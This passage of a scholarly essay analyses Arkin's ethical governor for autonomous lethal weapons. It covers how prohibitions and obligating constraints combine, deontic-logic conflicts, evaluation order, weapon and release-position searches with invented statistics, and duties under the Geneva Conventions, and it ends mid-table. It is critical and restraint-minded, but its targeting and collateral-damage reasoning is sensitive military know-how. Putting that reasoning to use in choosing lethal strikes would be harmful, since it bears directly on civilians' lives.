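A new rule of either kind also leaves the verdict unchanged wherever its condition is false. If the staff add a ban on attacks near schools, they don't have to test the weapon's behaviour in the desert again. This is an advantage over a neural network, where training on pictures of schools might also change how the network classifies trucks. Arkin's claim is therefore correct about the logic, since people can add rules one at a time without disrupting the existing ones.

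Adding an obligating constraint leaves the old verdicts unchanged, but that does not make the system safe. Suppose an aircraft has orders to attack only tanks, and its designers have written the prohibitions that tank attacks need. The staff then add another obligating constraint, "enemy musters must be engaged". This covers groups of surrendering soldiers, groups of wounded, and soldiers mixed with the villagers they are talking to. The designers may have had no reason to consider these cases when the targets were tanks, and the old prohibitions are no longer enough. So whenever the staff add an obligating constraint, they have to review every kind of attack it calls for and decide what should block it.

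Where a programmer puts a restriction matters too. Arkin told Fondazione Bassetti that one of the first obligating constraints might require the robot to return fire inside a kill zone after checking electronically that the shooter is not on its own side. Let U mean "fired upon in the kill zone" and A mean "the target is an ally". The programmer could write the check into the obligating constraint, as U ∧ ¬A, or leave the constraint as U and make A a prohibition. The two versions give the same verdicts as long as there is only one obligating constraint.

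Now let the staff add a second one, T, for tanks. If A is a prohibition, an attack passes when

(U ∨ T) ∧ ¬A,

with ∨ for "or", and allied tanks are safe. If the check is part of the obligating constraint, an attack passes when

(U ∧ ¬A) ∨ T,

and the aircraft may fire on an allied tank. A restriction that should always hold belongs among the prohibitions, where it limits every obligating constraint, including those that people add years later.

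A new prohibition can lead to more deaths even though it reduces the number of permitted attacks, as the algebra guarantees. Once an attack has passed the test, the proportionality procedure picks the release position with the least expected harm among those that break no prohibition. For example, the least harmful place to drop a bomb might be beside an empty chapel, and the next best might be on a road with two civilians on it. A new prohibition that protects the chapel would rule out the safer position. If the expected harm on the road is within the mission's limit, the bomb would fall there instead, and the two civilians may die.

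### Forgetting a rule

If the staff forget an obligating constraint, the aircraft passes over targets they wanted it to attack. The mission may fail, but someone can notice the omission, add the rule and send the aircraft out again. If the staff forget a prohibition, the aircraft may attack people or places that the law protects, and nobody can undo that.

This is the best argument for the design. People who write long lists of rules will forget some, so it makes sense for at least one kind of omission to leave the weapon idle. This also fits Arkin's view, which he repeated to Fondazione Bassetti, that losing a robot hardly matters.

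The asymmetry is not perfect, though, because holding fire sometimes leads to deaths. Soldiers under attack may be relying on an armed aircraft to cover them when nobody has given it an obligating constraint for that situation. They may have other help, or a commander may be able to use the aircraft's weapons himself, but they could also be killed because the aircraft did not fire. The principle is easiest to defend for a mission like the simulated one, in which the aircraft is looking for targets and nobody's life depends on its firing.

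### Situations nobody foresaw

An interviewer at Fondazione Bassetti asked Arkin how he would deal with scenarios that were extremely unlikely but would have tremendous effects. Arkin replied that firing is forbidden by default: "Start with a null hypothesis, the system can't fire, period". The robot does not need a rule for every strange event, because it will not shoot in any situation outside the few it has orders for.

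This answers the question only for strange events that lie outside every obligating constraint. An enemy convoy carrying prisoners, or tanks of poisonous gas upwind of a town, still triggers the rule that requires the aircraft to engage convoys. The aircraft may therefore attack unless somebody wrote a prohibition about prisoners or gas. A rule applies whenever its condition is true, whatever else is true, so it covers even situations nobody foresaw.

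An obligating constraint with fewer conditions covers more situations. Suppose the evidence generator can produce ten independent assertions, each true or false. Together they can describe 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different situations. If a constraint requires two particular assertions to be true, the other eight can vary, so 2⁸ = 256 of those situations trigger it. If it requires six, only 2⁴ = 16 do. The staff could perhaps examine 16 situations one by one before a mission, but they are unlikely to do so for 256. Situations can also differ in ways the ten assertions don't cover. If none of the ten is about gas, a convoy with gas and a convoy without it have the same description.

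Protection against surprises therefore depends more on how narrowly people write the obligating constraints than on default denial itself. Arkin seems to have understood this, since he asked for situations very limited and easy to recognise. "Fire when fired upon, inside a kill zone, if the shooter is not an ally" fits that description fairly well, but the rule his group used in the simulation, "Enemy convoys must be engaged", does not fit it.

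The system's access controls don't reflect this. The two-key rule covers only long-term memory, which holds no obligating constraints. So it takes two people to add a permanent ban on attacking dams, but one person can order the aircraft to attack every muster it finds. The ban could only make the aircraft hold its fire more often. Although commanders in a hurry would probably dislike it, it would be more logical to require two people to delete a prohibition or add an obligating constraint, because these changes allow the weapon to kill people it would otherwise have left alone. One person could then add a prohibition or delete an obligating constraint.

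## What an obligation to fire means

Arkin's group authorised the simulated aircraft to attack enemy convoys, but the rule they wrote for the governor was "Enemy convoys must be engaged", which turns the permission into a duty. Rules of engagement contain permissive measures, which allow a unit to use certain kinds of force, and in his 2007 technical report Arkin deliberately strengthened these into obligations.

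Real rules of engagement are often less definite. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of a US Army handbook for military lawyers, calls them "the commanders' tools for regulating the use of force". In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues quote an American military definition, under which the rules set out when US forces "will initiate and/or continue combat engagement". The word "will" could mean that the forces must attack in those circumstances, or only that they must not attack in others. Soldiers learn to act despite this ambiguity. Infantry training teaches them to attack without hesitation once they have identified an enemy, but a soldier who has permission to fire at armed men on a bridge knows that he can also let them go.

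### Whether the stronger word adds restraint

It may seem odd to restrain a weapon by replacing "may" with "must". Arkin's reasoning is easier to follow as a series of steps:

1. The laws of war permit attacks on nearly all enemy combatants, which is far more than a commander wants on any one mission.
2. A machine should not decide for itself which of these lawful targets to attack.
3. So a person with authority should specify each kind of target beforehand.
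4. A permission leaves the decision to the machine, whereas an obligation takes it away.
5. So the machine should fire only when it has an obligation to.

The first premise is true, and the second is hard to dispute. Opponents of autonomous weapons accept the second premise, though they would go further and keep the machine from attacking anyone. The third step follows if the machine is to fire at all.

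The fourth step is the questionable one, because "permission" can mean two things. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished weak permission, where no rule forbids an action, from strong permission, where a rule expressly allows it. A soldier has weak permission to attack an enemy truck if nobody has banned the attack. He has strong permission if his orders state that he may attack enemy trucks on the coast road before noon. Weak permission leaves the choice of target open, as Arkin feared, but strong permission can specify the target as narrowly as any obligation.

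The prototype's restraint comes from requiring explicit authorisation, and calling that authorisation an obligation does not add to it. Suppose a programmer renames every obligation in the rule files as an authorisation and changes "must be engaged" to "may be engaged" in the descriptions, but leaves the logical forms alone and has the software treat the renamed rules as it treated the old ones. The same situations still trigger the same rules, so Called \ Blocked is unchanged and the governor gives the same verdict on every attack.

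A weapon that may carry out only the attacks that the rules of engagement require (O) is more restricted than a soldier, who may carry out any attack they permit (R). But if the staff convert every permission into an obligation, O becomes as large as R and this safeguard disappears. The design therefore works only if someone leaves some permitted attacks out of O.

In the prototype, the machine can still have a choice when it is obliged to fire, though Arkin could reply that an obligation removes its freedom to choose, since the robot fires "because it must". Suppose an aircraft with one bomb left finds two enemy convoys on open roads, several kilometres apart. The rule about convoys applies to both, but the aircraft can attack only one. Which one it bombs depends on which attack the controller proposes first, and the governor has no rule for choosing between them.

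The word might still affect the people who write the rules. An officer who would readily sign "the aircraft may attack convoys" might think harder before signing "the aircraft must attack every convoy", and add conditions. This would be a benefit, but it is a guess about how officers behave. The prototype's broad rule about convoys gives that guess little support, even though the group limited the rule to a particular level of military necessity.

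### Duty and licence

Arkin defines an obligating constraint as one that requires the behaviour it describes. In the governor, however, it works as a licence to fire rather than a duty in the ordinary sense, so an aircraft that meets an enemy convoy can fly past without violating the constraint.

The difference arises because the governor only changes proposed lethal responses. Arkin and colleagues define it as a mapping from a proposed lethal response to a permissible one, which may be the null response ø (no action). If the controller proposes ø, the governor never replaces it with an attack, however many obligating constraints are triggered.

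The cases in which a duty and a licence would have different consequences are these:

| Situation | If the convoy rule is a duty | If it is a licence | What the governor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller proposes no attack on a convoy | The aircraft breaks the rule | The aircraft breaks no rule | Nothing |
| The convoy is beside a church | The aircraft must break one rule or the other | The prohibition prevents the attack | Suppresses the attack |
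| No available weapon keeps civilian harm low enough | The aircraft fails to carry out its duty | The aircraft breaks no rule | Suppresses the attack |

In all three cases, the governor behaves as though the rule were a licence. The published algorithm became clearer about the last case. In the 2009 version, the step that optimises proportionality led straight to "Engage Target", though according to the accompanying text the governor would suppress an attack with no acceptable release position. Arkin and colleagues added the missing branch to the later version, so that the aircraft holds its fire and continues its mission if the attack cannot be made proportionate.

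An engineer who took the word "obligation" literally could make the weapon more dangerous by connecting C_Obligate to the controller, so that a triggered constraint makes the controller propose an attack. The same rule would then both prompt the proposal and help to approve it. Arkin's group wanted the governor to be a separate check on each attack, but if a staff officer had written the convoy rule too broadly, his mistake would affect both the proposal and the check.

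A duty to fire would also leave no room for mercy. In their more recent paper, funded by the US Defense Department's research agency DARPA, Arkin and colleagues discuss lawful attacks that a soldier might be right not to make. For example, the law may allow him to shoot at an openly hostile child soldier, but they ask whether he could do something else. They also consider dishonourable attacks, and attacks that would win a skirmish but turn the next generation into enemies. When an attack would be dishonourable, they accept that it may be better to abandon it.

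They propose a score for autonomous weapons that reflects this. A number would measure legal compliance, with 0 for an illegal use and 1 for the legal minimum. Added letters could mark ethical abilities beyond what the law demands, including a D for helping soldiers reason about difficult choices. The score makes sense only if an attack can be lawful, and within the mission's orders, without being a duty. If a robot had a duty to attack every armed enemy it identified, sparing the child would be disobedience.

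The licence reading allows the child to be spared, but the governor cannot make that decision itself. If the child is part of an enemy muster, a rule calls for attacks on musters, and no prohibition mentions children, then the attack passes the test. To spare the child, either the controller has to refrain from proposing the attack or somebody has to add a prohibition.

### The contradiction in deontic logic

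The second row of the table describes a problem that logicians have studied in detail. Standard deontic logic, which developed from von Wright's work in the 1950s, uses the operators O (obligatory), P (permitted) and F (forbidden). Logicians usually take O as basic and define the others from it. If a is an action and ¬a is refraining from it, then

P(a) ↔ ¬O(¬a), and

F(a) ↔ O(¬a).

The logic also contains the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted:

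O(a) → P(a).

One way to understand the principle is to imagine all the situations in which everybody complies with every rule. An obligatory action happens in all of them, a permitted action in at least one, and a forbidden action in none. As long as there is at least one such situation, an obligatory action happens in it and is therefore also permitted.

Now let a be an attack on the convoy beside the church, and read the rule about convoys as a real duty. The two rules then lead to a contradiction:

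1. O(a), from the rule that enemy convoys must be engaged.
2. F(a), from the rule that protects cultural property.
3. P(a), from line 1 and the principle that what is obligatory is permitted.
4. ¬O(¬a), from line 3 and the definition of P.
5. O(¬a), from line 2 and the definition of F.

Lines 4 and 5 cannot both be true. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so a program using it could prove that the aircraft should bomb the hospital. Some logicians have built systems that allow conflicting duties, but the standard system does not.

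The governor avoids the contradiction by ranking prohibitions above obligating constraints. Let Called(a) and Blocked(a) mean that the attack is in the sets Called and Blocked. The governor's verdicts on the two sets then need only one deontic rule:

F(a) ↔ Blocked(a) ∨ ¬Called(a).

An attack is forbidden if a prohibition blocks it or if nobody has called for it. The definitions above make an action permitted exactly when it is not forbidden, so

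P(a) ↔ Called(a) ∧ ¬Blocked(a).

For the convoy beside the church, Called(a) and Blocked(a) are both true, so the attack is forbidden. This creates no contradiction, because Called(a) does not imply O(a) or P(a). The formula never uses O to require an attack.

Arkin could keep the word "obligation" by treating the rule about convoys as a duty that applies only when no prohibition does. This would also remove the contradiction. But the aircraft would then have a duty to attack every convoy on an open road, and the governor does not enforce such a duty.

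### Whether the laws of war ever require killing

The licence reading also fits the law better. Article 43 of Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, gives combatants "the right to participate directly in hostilities" but does not oblige them to fight. Article 52 limits attacks to military objectives without requiring anyone to attack them. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary international law.

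The duties of commanders come closest to an exception. Article 87 requires states to make their commanders prevent breaches of the Conventions and the protocol and, where necessary, suppress them. A commander who finds his men murdering prisoners and stops them by shouting an order has met this duty without firing. If he could stop them only by shooting at them, one could argue that the law requires him to shoot. Even then, his duty is to stop the murders, whereas an obligating constraint requires lethal force itself.

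Similarly, the UN Security Council generally authorises peacekeeping forces to use "all necessary measures" to carry out their mandate, which may include protecting civilians. This is a permission to use force, and each use must still comply with any other applicable law.

Duties to fight come from national law and military orders. Article 99 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, punishes a service member who, before the enemy, wilfully fails to do his utmost to engage or destroy enemy troops he has a duty to engage or destroy. The article applies only where that duty already exists, usually because a superior has given an order. Arkin was therefore right to take the requirements to attack from the rules of engagement rather than the laws of war.

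His design cannot fully represent one standing duty. The US standing rules of engagement give unit commanders an obligation, as well as a right, to defend their units. According to *Rules of Engagement*, the June 2005 version was still current in 2020. The governor keeps standing rules in long-term memory, which can hold only prohibitions and so cannot hold this obligation. The staff could add an obligating constraint for self-defence to each mission's rules, but they might forget. The constraint would also cover only part of the duty, because a commander can sometimes defend his unit by withdrawing it, but an obligating constraint can require only lethal force.

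### Duties that fit neither set

Both kinds of rule in the governor concern lethal force, so it cannot represent an obligation to do anything else. Many of the law's duties require non-lethal acts, such as giving a warning, checking a target again or fetching a doctor. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge in their recent paper that the laws of war contain prohibitions, permissions and obligations, and suggest that deontic logic could formalise them.

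Programmers can rewrite some of these duties as prohibitions. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Let C mean that the attack may affect civilians, W that someone has given an effective warning, and E that circumstances permit one. A prohibition with the condition

C ∧ E ∧ ¬W

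would block the attack until someone gave the warning. It would not make anyone give it. But if nobody does, the aircraft holds its fire and no unlawful attack takes place, because the duty to warn applies only to those who attack. The translation is therefore a good one, provided that some other part of the system can issue warnings and put W on the blackboard.

The duty to verify is harder to translate. The same article requires planners and commanders to do everything feasible to verify that they are attacking a military objective. The governor uses a threshold of certainty. Once the aircraft reaches it, the target counts as discriminated, even if another pass would take two minutes, put nobody at risk and reveal that the supposed soldiers are carrying farm tools. The legal duty depends on what else the attacker could do, but the threshold stays the same regardless. A programmer could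 add a prohibition on firing when another look is feasible, but the evidence generator would then have to judge feasibility.

Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. This includes decisions that don't involve an attack, such as where to fly a damaged aircraft that may crash. The governor examines only proposed lethal actions, so neither set of rules covers these decisions.

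The duty to care for the wounded doesn't depend on an attack either. Article 15 of the First Geneva Convention requires the parties, particularly after an engagement, to take all possible measures to search for and collect the wounded and sick without delay. An aircraft that can't collect the wounded can still circle the wreckage and transmit the survivors' position. A prohibition on firing won't make it do this, and an obligating constraint with the condition "wounded soldiers are present" would be far worse, since it would authorise an attack on them.

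The algorithm does contain one instruction of this kind. If a previously identified target has surrendered or is wounded, the robot is to treat him as a noncombatant and notify friendly forces to take him prisoner. The designers wrote this directly into the program instead of storing it as a constraint, so staff can't switch it on or off with an active flag. They also put it in the branch that runs after a prohibition has blocked an attack, so the controller must propose to attack the wounded man before the governor will report him. If a better controller recognises that he is wounded and doesn't propose an attack, the governor never runs the test and sends no message, and he could be left lying there unless another part of the robot reports him.

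Human commanders remain responsible for these duties, and can meet them by sending medics or asking someone else to broadcast a warning. The gap matters most if commanders assume that a robot with the laws of war in its memory will do everything the law requires. The designers could close the gap by adding a third set of rules that require non-lethal actions under certain conditions. But a component that applied these rules would have to start actions as well as stop them, so it would no longer be only a filter. Its duties could also conflict, for example if descending to look for survivors meant not giving a village a required warning.

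## Why prohibitions are checked first

The governor checks its prohibitions before its obligating constraints, and when rules of both kinds are triggered, the prohibitions override the obligations. They would do so in either order, so a version that checked the obligating constraints first would permit exactly the same attacks. The order does affect other things, including what happens to wounded enemies, and in a system built differently it could determine whether a hospital is destroyed.

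### The algorithm from start to finish

The published algorithm is a loop. Each pass puts one lethal action proposed by the controller through five checks.

1. The loop runs only while someone has authorised lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has assumed responsibility.
2. If the target is not sufficiently discriminated, the software skips the remaining checks and reports its status.
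3. If any prohibition is triggered, the aircraft does not attack. The software then checks whether the target is someone it identified earlier who has surrendered or is wounded. If so, it reclassifies him as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner. Otherwise it reports the problem, asks for a new plan and continues the mission.
4. If no obligating constraint is triggered, the aircraft does not attack and continues the mission.
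5. The software looks for a weapon and a release position that keep civilian harm acceptably low. If it finds them, the aircraft attacks. If it doesn't, the branch added in 2012 makes the aircraft hold its fire.

A loop of this kind normally tests its condition only at the start of each iteration. If an engineer copied the algorithm literally and a commander withdrew authorisation during step 5, the aircraft could finish that iteration and fire. A careful engineer would repeat the first check just before the aircraft fires.

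### Order and priority

The order of evaluation is the sequence in which the software runs its checks. Priority determines which rule prevails when two rules disagree.

An attack must pass both step 3 and step 4, so the order of the two steps doesn't change which attacks are allowed. In the same way, a cinema that admits only adults with tickets turns away the same people whether it checks tickets or ages first. Communications of the ACM described the governor as searching for an obligation first and prohibitions second, which is accurate as a description of which attacks pass.

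Prohibitions take priority because the weapon may fire only if no prohibition is violated and an obligating constraint is triggered. A triggered obligating constraint therefore cannot make up for a violated prohibition.

### Lists in which the first match decides

Many firewalls work differently. They go down an ordered list of rules, obey the first one that matches and ignore the rest. Suppose an engineer builds a governor like this. A prohibition that matches means "hold fire", an obligating constraint that matches means "fire", and the aircraft holds its fire if nothing matches. Leaving the proportionality check aside, the verdicts are:

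| Rules triggered | Example | Governor, either order | First match, prohibitions at the top | First match, obligations at the top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind | Lone truck on an open road | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Obligating constraint only | Convoy on an open road | Fire | Fire | Fire |
| Prohibition only | Lone truck beside a church | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Both kinds | Convoy beside a church | Hold | Hold | Fire |

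If the software checked obligations first, it would allow an attack that is both required and forbidden. In fact, the prohibitions would never change a verdict, because the software would reach them only when no obligating constraint matched, and in that case the aircraft would hold its fire anyway.

The same thing can happen by accident in a list that starts out in the right order. Suppose a lawyer notices that no rule protects dams. If a programmer adds one at the bottom of the list, it has no effect. If the programmer adds it halfway down, it limits only the obligating constraints below it. The governor avoids this problem because a prohibition has the same force wherever it appears in the file.

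Another remedy is to write the ranking into the rules. *Reasoning in Non-Probabilistic Uncertainty* (2017) describes a method that adds an exception to the lower-ranking rule's condition, so that the rule does not apply when the higher-ranking one does. The convoy rule would then cover only convoys to which no prohibition applies, and the rules could safely be checked in any order. But if each exception named one prohibition, a file with 50 prohibitions and 20 obligating constraints would need 1,000 exceptions. Adding a prohibition would also require editing all 20 obligating constraints.

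The order in which people state the rules can also matter. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024), in *A Defeasible Deontic Calculus for Resolving Norm Conflicts*, list three common ways to settle a conflict: prefer the more specific rule, the more recent one, or the one from the higher authority. They prove that in their system the later of two directly opposed instructions wins. If your sister tells you that you must help cook on Monday, and afterwards that you can't help cook in the morning, then helping on Monday morning is forbidden. If she gives the instructions in the opposite order, it is obligatory. Preferring the later instruction works well when someone changes her mind, but it would be dangerous in a weapon because mission orders are nearly always more recent than the Geneva Conventions.

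*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, describes an AI assistant that has to respect a user's changing wishes about her medical records. The default version of this system comes closer to the governor. It forbids an action unless the user has allowed it, and an obligation makes an action permissible but doesn't give the assistant an intention to act. If an obligation and a prohibition overlap and neither contains the other, as with attacks on convoys and attacks near churches, the prohibition applies in the overlap, whichever came first. But the user can create an exception to an earlier prohibition by later stating a narrower obligation. Under that rule, a new order to attack convoys beside churches would override the ban on attacks near churches, whereas in the governor the ban would still apply,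 however recent or precise the order was.

### What the order changes in the governor

Swapping steps 3 and 4 would change the governor's behaviour after a refusal in only one of the four cases, when an attack triggers a prohibition but no obligating constraint. The lone truck beside the church is an example. In the published order, the governor reports the prohibition on attacks near cultural landmarks and asks for a new plan. If the steps were swapped, it would find no obligation to attack and continue the mission without checking the prohibitions.

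The published order therefore gives the operator more information. If an aircraft repeatedly reports that its controller has proposed attacks on trucks beside churches, engineers can repair the controller before anyone adds an obligating constraint for trucks.

How much the operator learns also depends on whether the interpreter stops at the first triggered prohibition. Stopping there saves time, since one prohibition is enough for a refusal. But if the truck is also outside the mission boundaries, the operator might hear only about the church, plan around it, and then be refused again. The design provides for reports that name several constraints, but the interpreter can produce them only if it keeps checking after the first triggered prohibition.

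Requesting a new plan is less useful in this case. The planner might have the aircraft circle until the truck leaves the church, but the governor would block the attack again because no rule requires attacking lone trucks. Checking the obligating constraints first would avoid the wasted flight.

Checking obligations first would also save some computing. With 200 prohibitions and 5 obligating constraints, an attack that triggers none of them takes 205 evaluations in the published order and 5 in the reverse order. The difference hardly matters when the conditions are this simple.

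The branch for surrendered and wounded enemies matters more. Suppose the aircraft's orders cover musters, convoys and tanks, and it detects one wounded soldier crawling away from a wreck. Its controller proposes to attack him. This triggers a prohibition on attacking the wounded, so the software enters the branch and friendly forces learn that there is a prisoner to collect. If the software checked obligations first, it would find no obligating constraint for a single soldier and continue the mission. The aircraft still would not shoot him, but friendly forces would not know to collect him.

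This is a good reason to keep the published order, but it more directly supports moving the branch that checks for surrendered and wounded people. If the software ran that check before applying either set of rules, the two sets could go in any order.

### The convoy between the hospital and the apartments

The software checks the prohibitions more than once. In another of the simulated missions, the aircraft finds an enemy convoy in its second kill zone. A hospital is close by to the west, a heavily populated apartment building is to the north and a stationary taxi is to the south. The situation triggers no prohibition but does trigger the rule that enemy convoys must be engaged, and the software moves on to step 5.

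The software begins with the most effective weapon and goes through the release positions from which that weapon would neutralise the target. It tests the prohibitions again at each position and discards any position that breaks one. For the remaining positions, it estimates the "carnage", a measure that combines damage to buildings with casualties, and keeps the position with the least. If that carnage is still too high for the target's importance, or if every position breaks a prohibition, the software turns to a less effective weapon. If no weapons are left, the governor suppresses the attack.

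Arkin's group made up the weapon statistics for the demonstration. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles they were:

| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Radius of structural damage | Radius of combatant casualties | Radius of noncombatant casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 0.5 ft | 1 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 10 ft | 20 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 500 ft | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft |

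A second set of hypothetical values limits the collateral damage according to the target's military necessity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

When the necessity is set at 2, the aircraft is allowed to cause only low collateral damage. It carries a Hellfire missile and a GBU-12 bomb, and the software tries the bomb first.

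To illustrate the search with invented distances, suppose the hospital is 300 feet west of the convoy and the apartment building is 400 feet north of it. A bomb that lands on the convoy damages both buildings, because both are within the 500-foot radius for structural damage. A bomb that lands 300 feet east and 200 feet south of the convoy is about 360 feet from it, 630 feet from the hospital and 670 feet from the apartments. The convoy is then well within the 1,000-foot radius for combatant casualties, and both buildings are outside the radius for structural damage.

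In the simulation, the software found such a position. The attack would damage neither building, though it might kill the people in the taxi. The governor treated this as low collateral damage and permitted the attack.

The software discards any position that would damage the hospital, however important the convoy is, because damaging the hospital is prohibited. It rejects a position that would damage the apartment building only because the harm is too great for a target of necessity 2. If the staff had entered a necessity of 5, the limit would have allowed high collateral damage, and the software might have accepted that position.

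Even the hospital's protection has a gap. The bomb can kill noncombatants up to 2,000 feet away, and it must land within 1,000 feet of the convoy to be effective. The hospital in the example is also within 1,000 feet of the convoy, so every effective release position would leave its patients inside the casualty radius. Arkin's group mentioned only the taxi's occupants as potential deaths. Presumably the software treated people inside an undamaged building as safe, or the simulated buildings were further away than in the example.

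The second test of the prohibitions also needs different evidence from the first. The published rule on cultural property refers to the target's position, which stays the same wherever the aircraft releases the bomb. To protect a church from the blast, the software has to produce a new assertion for each release position about which buildings the bomb would damage.

The order does change the outcome of the weapon search, because the software stops at the first weapon with an acceptable release position. Once it accepts the bomb, it never checks the Hellfires, whose 20-foot radius would very probably have spared the taxi. If each of the aircraft's four missiles has an independent 20% chance of success, firing all four gives a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁴), compared with 90% for one bomb. Some commanders would accept the lower figure to save the people in the taxi, and others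 would worry that the convoy would scatter after the first miss, but someone ought to make the comparison. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons to minimise civilian harm. Whatever one thinks of measuring proportionality with numbers, a search that compared the acceptable positions for all the weapons would come closer to meeting that duty.

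### Why a prohibition should win

A ban on attacking hospitals is also an obligation to leave them alone, so calling a rule a "prohibition" does not by itself rank it higher. The reason for ranking the hospital ban above the convoy rule has to come from who made the two rules or what they are about.

The legal argument for checking prohibitions first is that they come from the laws of war, which no commander can suspend. Soldiers must therefore refuse a manifestly unlawful order, and a court can convict them if they obey it. A weapon that put mission orders above the rule protecting hospitals would carry out orders that a soldier would have to refuse.

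This is enough to justify putting prohibitions from the laws of war first, but the governor ranks prohibitions from the rules of engagement just as high. A comment in the published algorithm attributes every refusal at step 3 to the laws of war, although the ban on attacks outside the mission boundaries comes from the same military authority as the convoy rule. The case for ranking the boundary rule above the convoy rule is more modest, and it is that an officer who orders attacks on convoys and also draws a boundary almost certainly means the boundary to limit the attacks.

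In her 1967 essay *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the British philosopher Philippa Foot made a moral argument that negative duties, such as the duty not to injure people, are generally stricter than positive duties, such as the duty to help them. In one of her examples, doctors can save five patients by making a gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient whom they cannot move. Foot thought that they must not make the gas. In another example, a hospital has only enough of a drug to save either one patient who needs all of it or five who need a fifth each. She thought that the doctors may save the five, because both of the conflicting duties are duties to help.

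The prohibition on attacking hospitals expresses a negative duty. At best, the convoy rule serves a positive duty, by protecting someone, but often it serves only the aims of the campaign. If Foot is right that a duty to save lives usually gives way to a duty not to take them, a mission order with less at stake should too.

The philosopher Robert Nozick drew a related distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Someone who treats respect for rights as a goal tries to minimise the total number of violations, which might mean violating one person's rights to prevent five other violations. Rights can instead be treated as "side constraints", which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal, including that one. The person first rules out the actions that violate rights and then chooses the best of the rest.

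Step 5 works this way. The software discards the release positions that break a prohibition, then minimises carnage among the rest. Arkin and colleagues describe the prohibitions as "inviolable constraints", and call the legal side of the design rights-based and the proportionality calculation utilitarian. But the governor's side constraints protect fewer people than Nozick's. The taxi's occupants have a right to life, yet their only protection from the bomb is a limit that depends on how important somebody thinks the convoy is. This is faithful to the laws of war, which allow some foreseen civilian deaths, but it falls far short of treating every person's rights as inviolable.

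### When refusing allows greater harm

A weapon that never breaks a prohibition may let something worse happen. Suppose the convoy carries rockets, its crew are about to fire them at a town, and every weapon that could stop them would damage the hospital next door. Striking the convoy might kill ten patients, but a hundred people in the town will die if it isn't struck. The law would treat the damage to the hospital mainly as a question of proportionality, because the convoy is the target. The governor's rule, however, is absolute. The software blocks the strike regardless of the deaths in the town, because its design treats doing nothing as permissible in every situation.

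Other designs do count the harm of failing to act. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018), a survey of systems with explicit ethical rules, describes the "ethical consequence engine" that Alan Winfield's group built at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. The engine simulates a robot's possible actions and the movements of the people around it, so the robot can leave its task to intercept someone walking into danger. The survey also describes ETHAN, which Dennis and others tested on scenarios with unmanned aircraft in emergencies. ETHAN ranks the available plans by the ethical principles they would violate. Its designers verified that it chose a plan that violated a principle only when every other plan was worse.

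One reply is that an aircraft about to crash is in a different position from one about to attack. ETHAN may have only harmful options, such as hitting people or hitting another aircraft. Foot discussed a similar case, in which the driver of a runaway tram can only steer it towards five people or towards one. Both options break a negative duty, so he should do the least harm. An armed aircraft can nearly always avoid injuring anyone by holding its fire. This explains why the governor doesn't need to rank violations, but it will satisfy only people who already agree with Foot that killing is worse than letting die.

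Defenders of the governor can also appeal to uncertainty. The attack would probably kill people at the hospital, while the deaths in the town depend on what the rocket crew do next. The Bristol robots could make useful forecasts because their designers made simplifying assumptions about where people were going, and nobody can simplify a war that much. But uncertainty is a good reason to refuse only when the two harms are similar, and a poor one when the deaths forecast in the town far outnumber those at the hospital. If the attack is certain to kill ten people and would save a hundred if the forecast is correct, counting lives alone favours the attack whenever the forecast has more than a 10% chance of being right. If it would save only twelve, the forecast needs more than an 83% chance.

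A better reply is that software might misapply the exception. To decide when to break a prohibition, the governor would need an estimate of the lives an attack would save, from sensors, intelligence reports or a commander who already wants the convoy destroyed. Any of these could be wrong or exaggerated, and every aircraft with the same software would act on the exception, even in missions its designers never imagined. The absolute rule will sometimes give the wrong answer too, but no claim about saving lives can override it.

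Refusal also leaves other options open, but only if there is time to use them. The aircraft might wait for the convoy to move, or a commander might warn the town. Nozick did not settle whether side constraints still hold when breaking one would avert a catastrophe. A designer who thinks the constraints give way in such cases must specify how large the catastrophe must be and who will judge that it is about to happen.

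## Exceptions and conflicts between rules

The governor's ban on attacking hospitals is stricter than the law it comes from. The Fourth Geneva Convention protects civilian hospitals, but under Article 19 a hospital can lose that protection if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian duties, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. The attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the warning is ignored.

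The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gave examples of harmful acts in its 1952 commentary on the Conventions' matching rule for military hospitals, including sheltering able-bodied soldiers, storing ammunition and posting military observers. The commentary also says that nobody can set a time limit when troops approaching a hospital meet heavy fire from every window, because they will shoot back at once.

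US soldiers in Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq, carried a card with a short version of the rule on hospitals. They were not to engage a hospital unless the enemy used it to commit acts harmful to US forces. Even then, they had to give a warning and wait a reasonable time, if the tactical situation permitted. Arkin quoted the card in his 2007 report, so he knew of the exception, but the hospital rule his group listed for its demonstrations doesn't include it.

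### The hospital rule with and without its exception

Suppose an enemy mortar crew has been firing from the roof of a hospital. Four assertions matter:

- H: the proposed attack would hit a hospital;
- M: the enemy has used the hospital for harmful acts outside its humanitarian duties;
- W: someone has given due warning;
- U: the time limit has passed and the misuse continues.

The flat prohibition has the condition H. With the exception, the condition becomes

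H ∧ ¬(M ∧ W ∧ U).

H is true in all of the following cases:

| Case | M | W | U | Flat rule | Rule with the exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No misuse | False | False | False | Blocks | Blocks |
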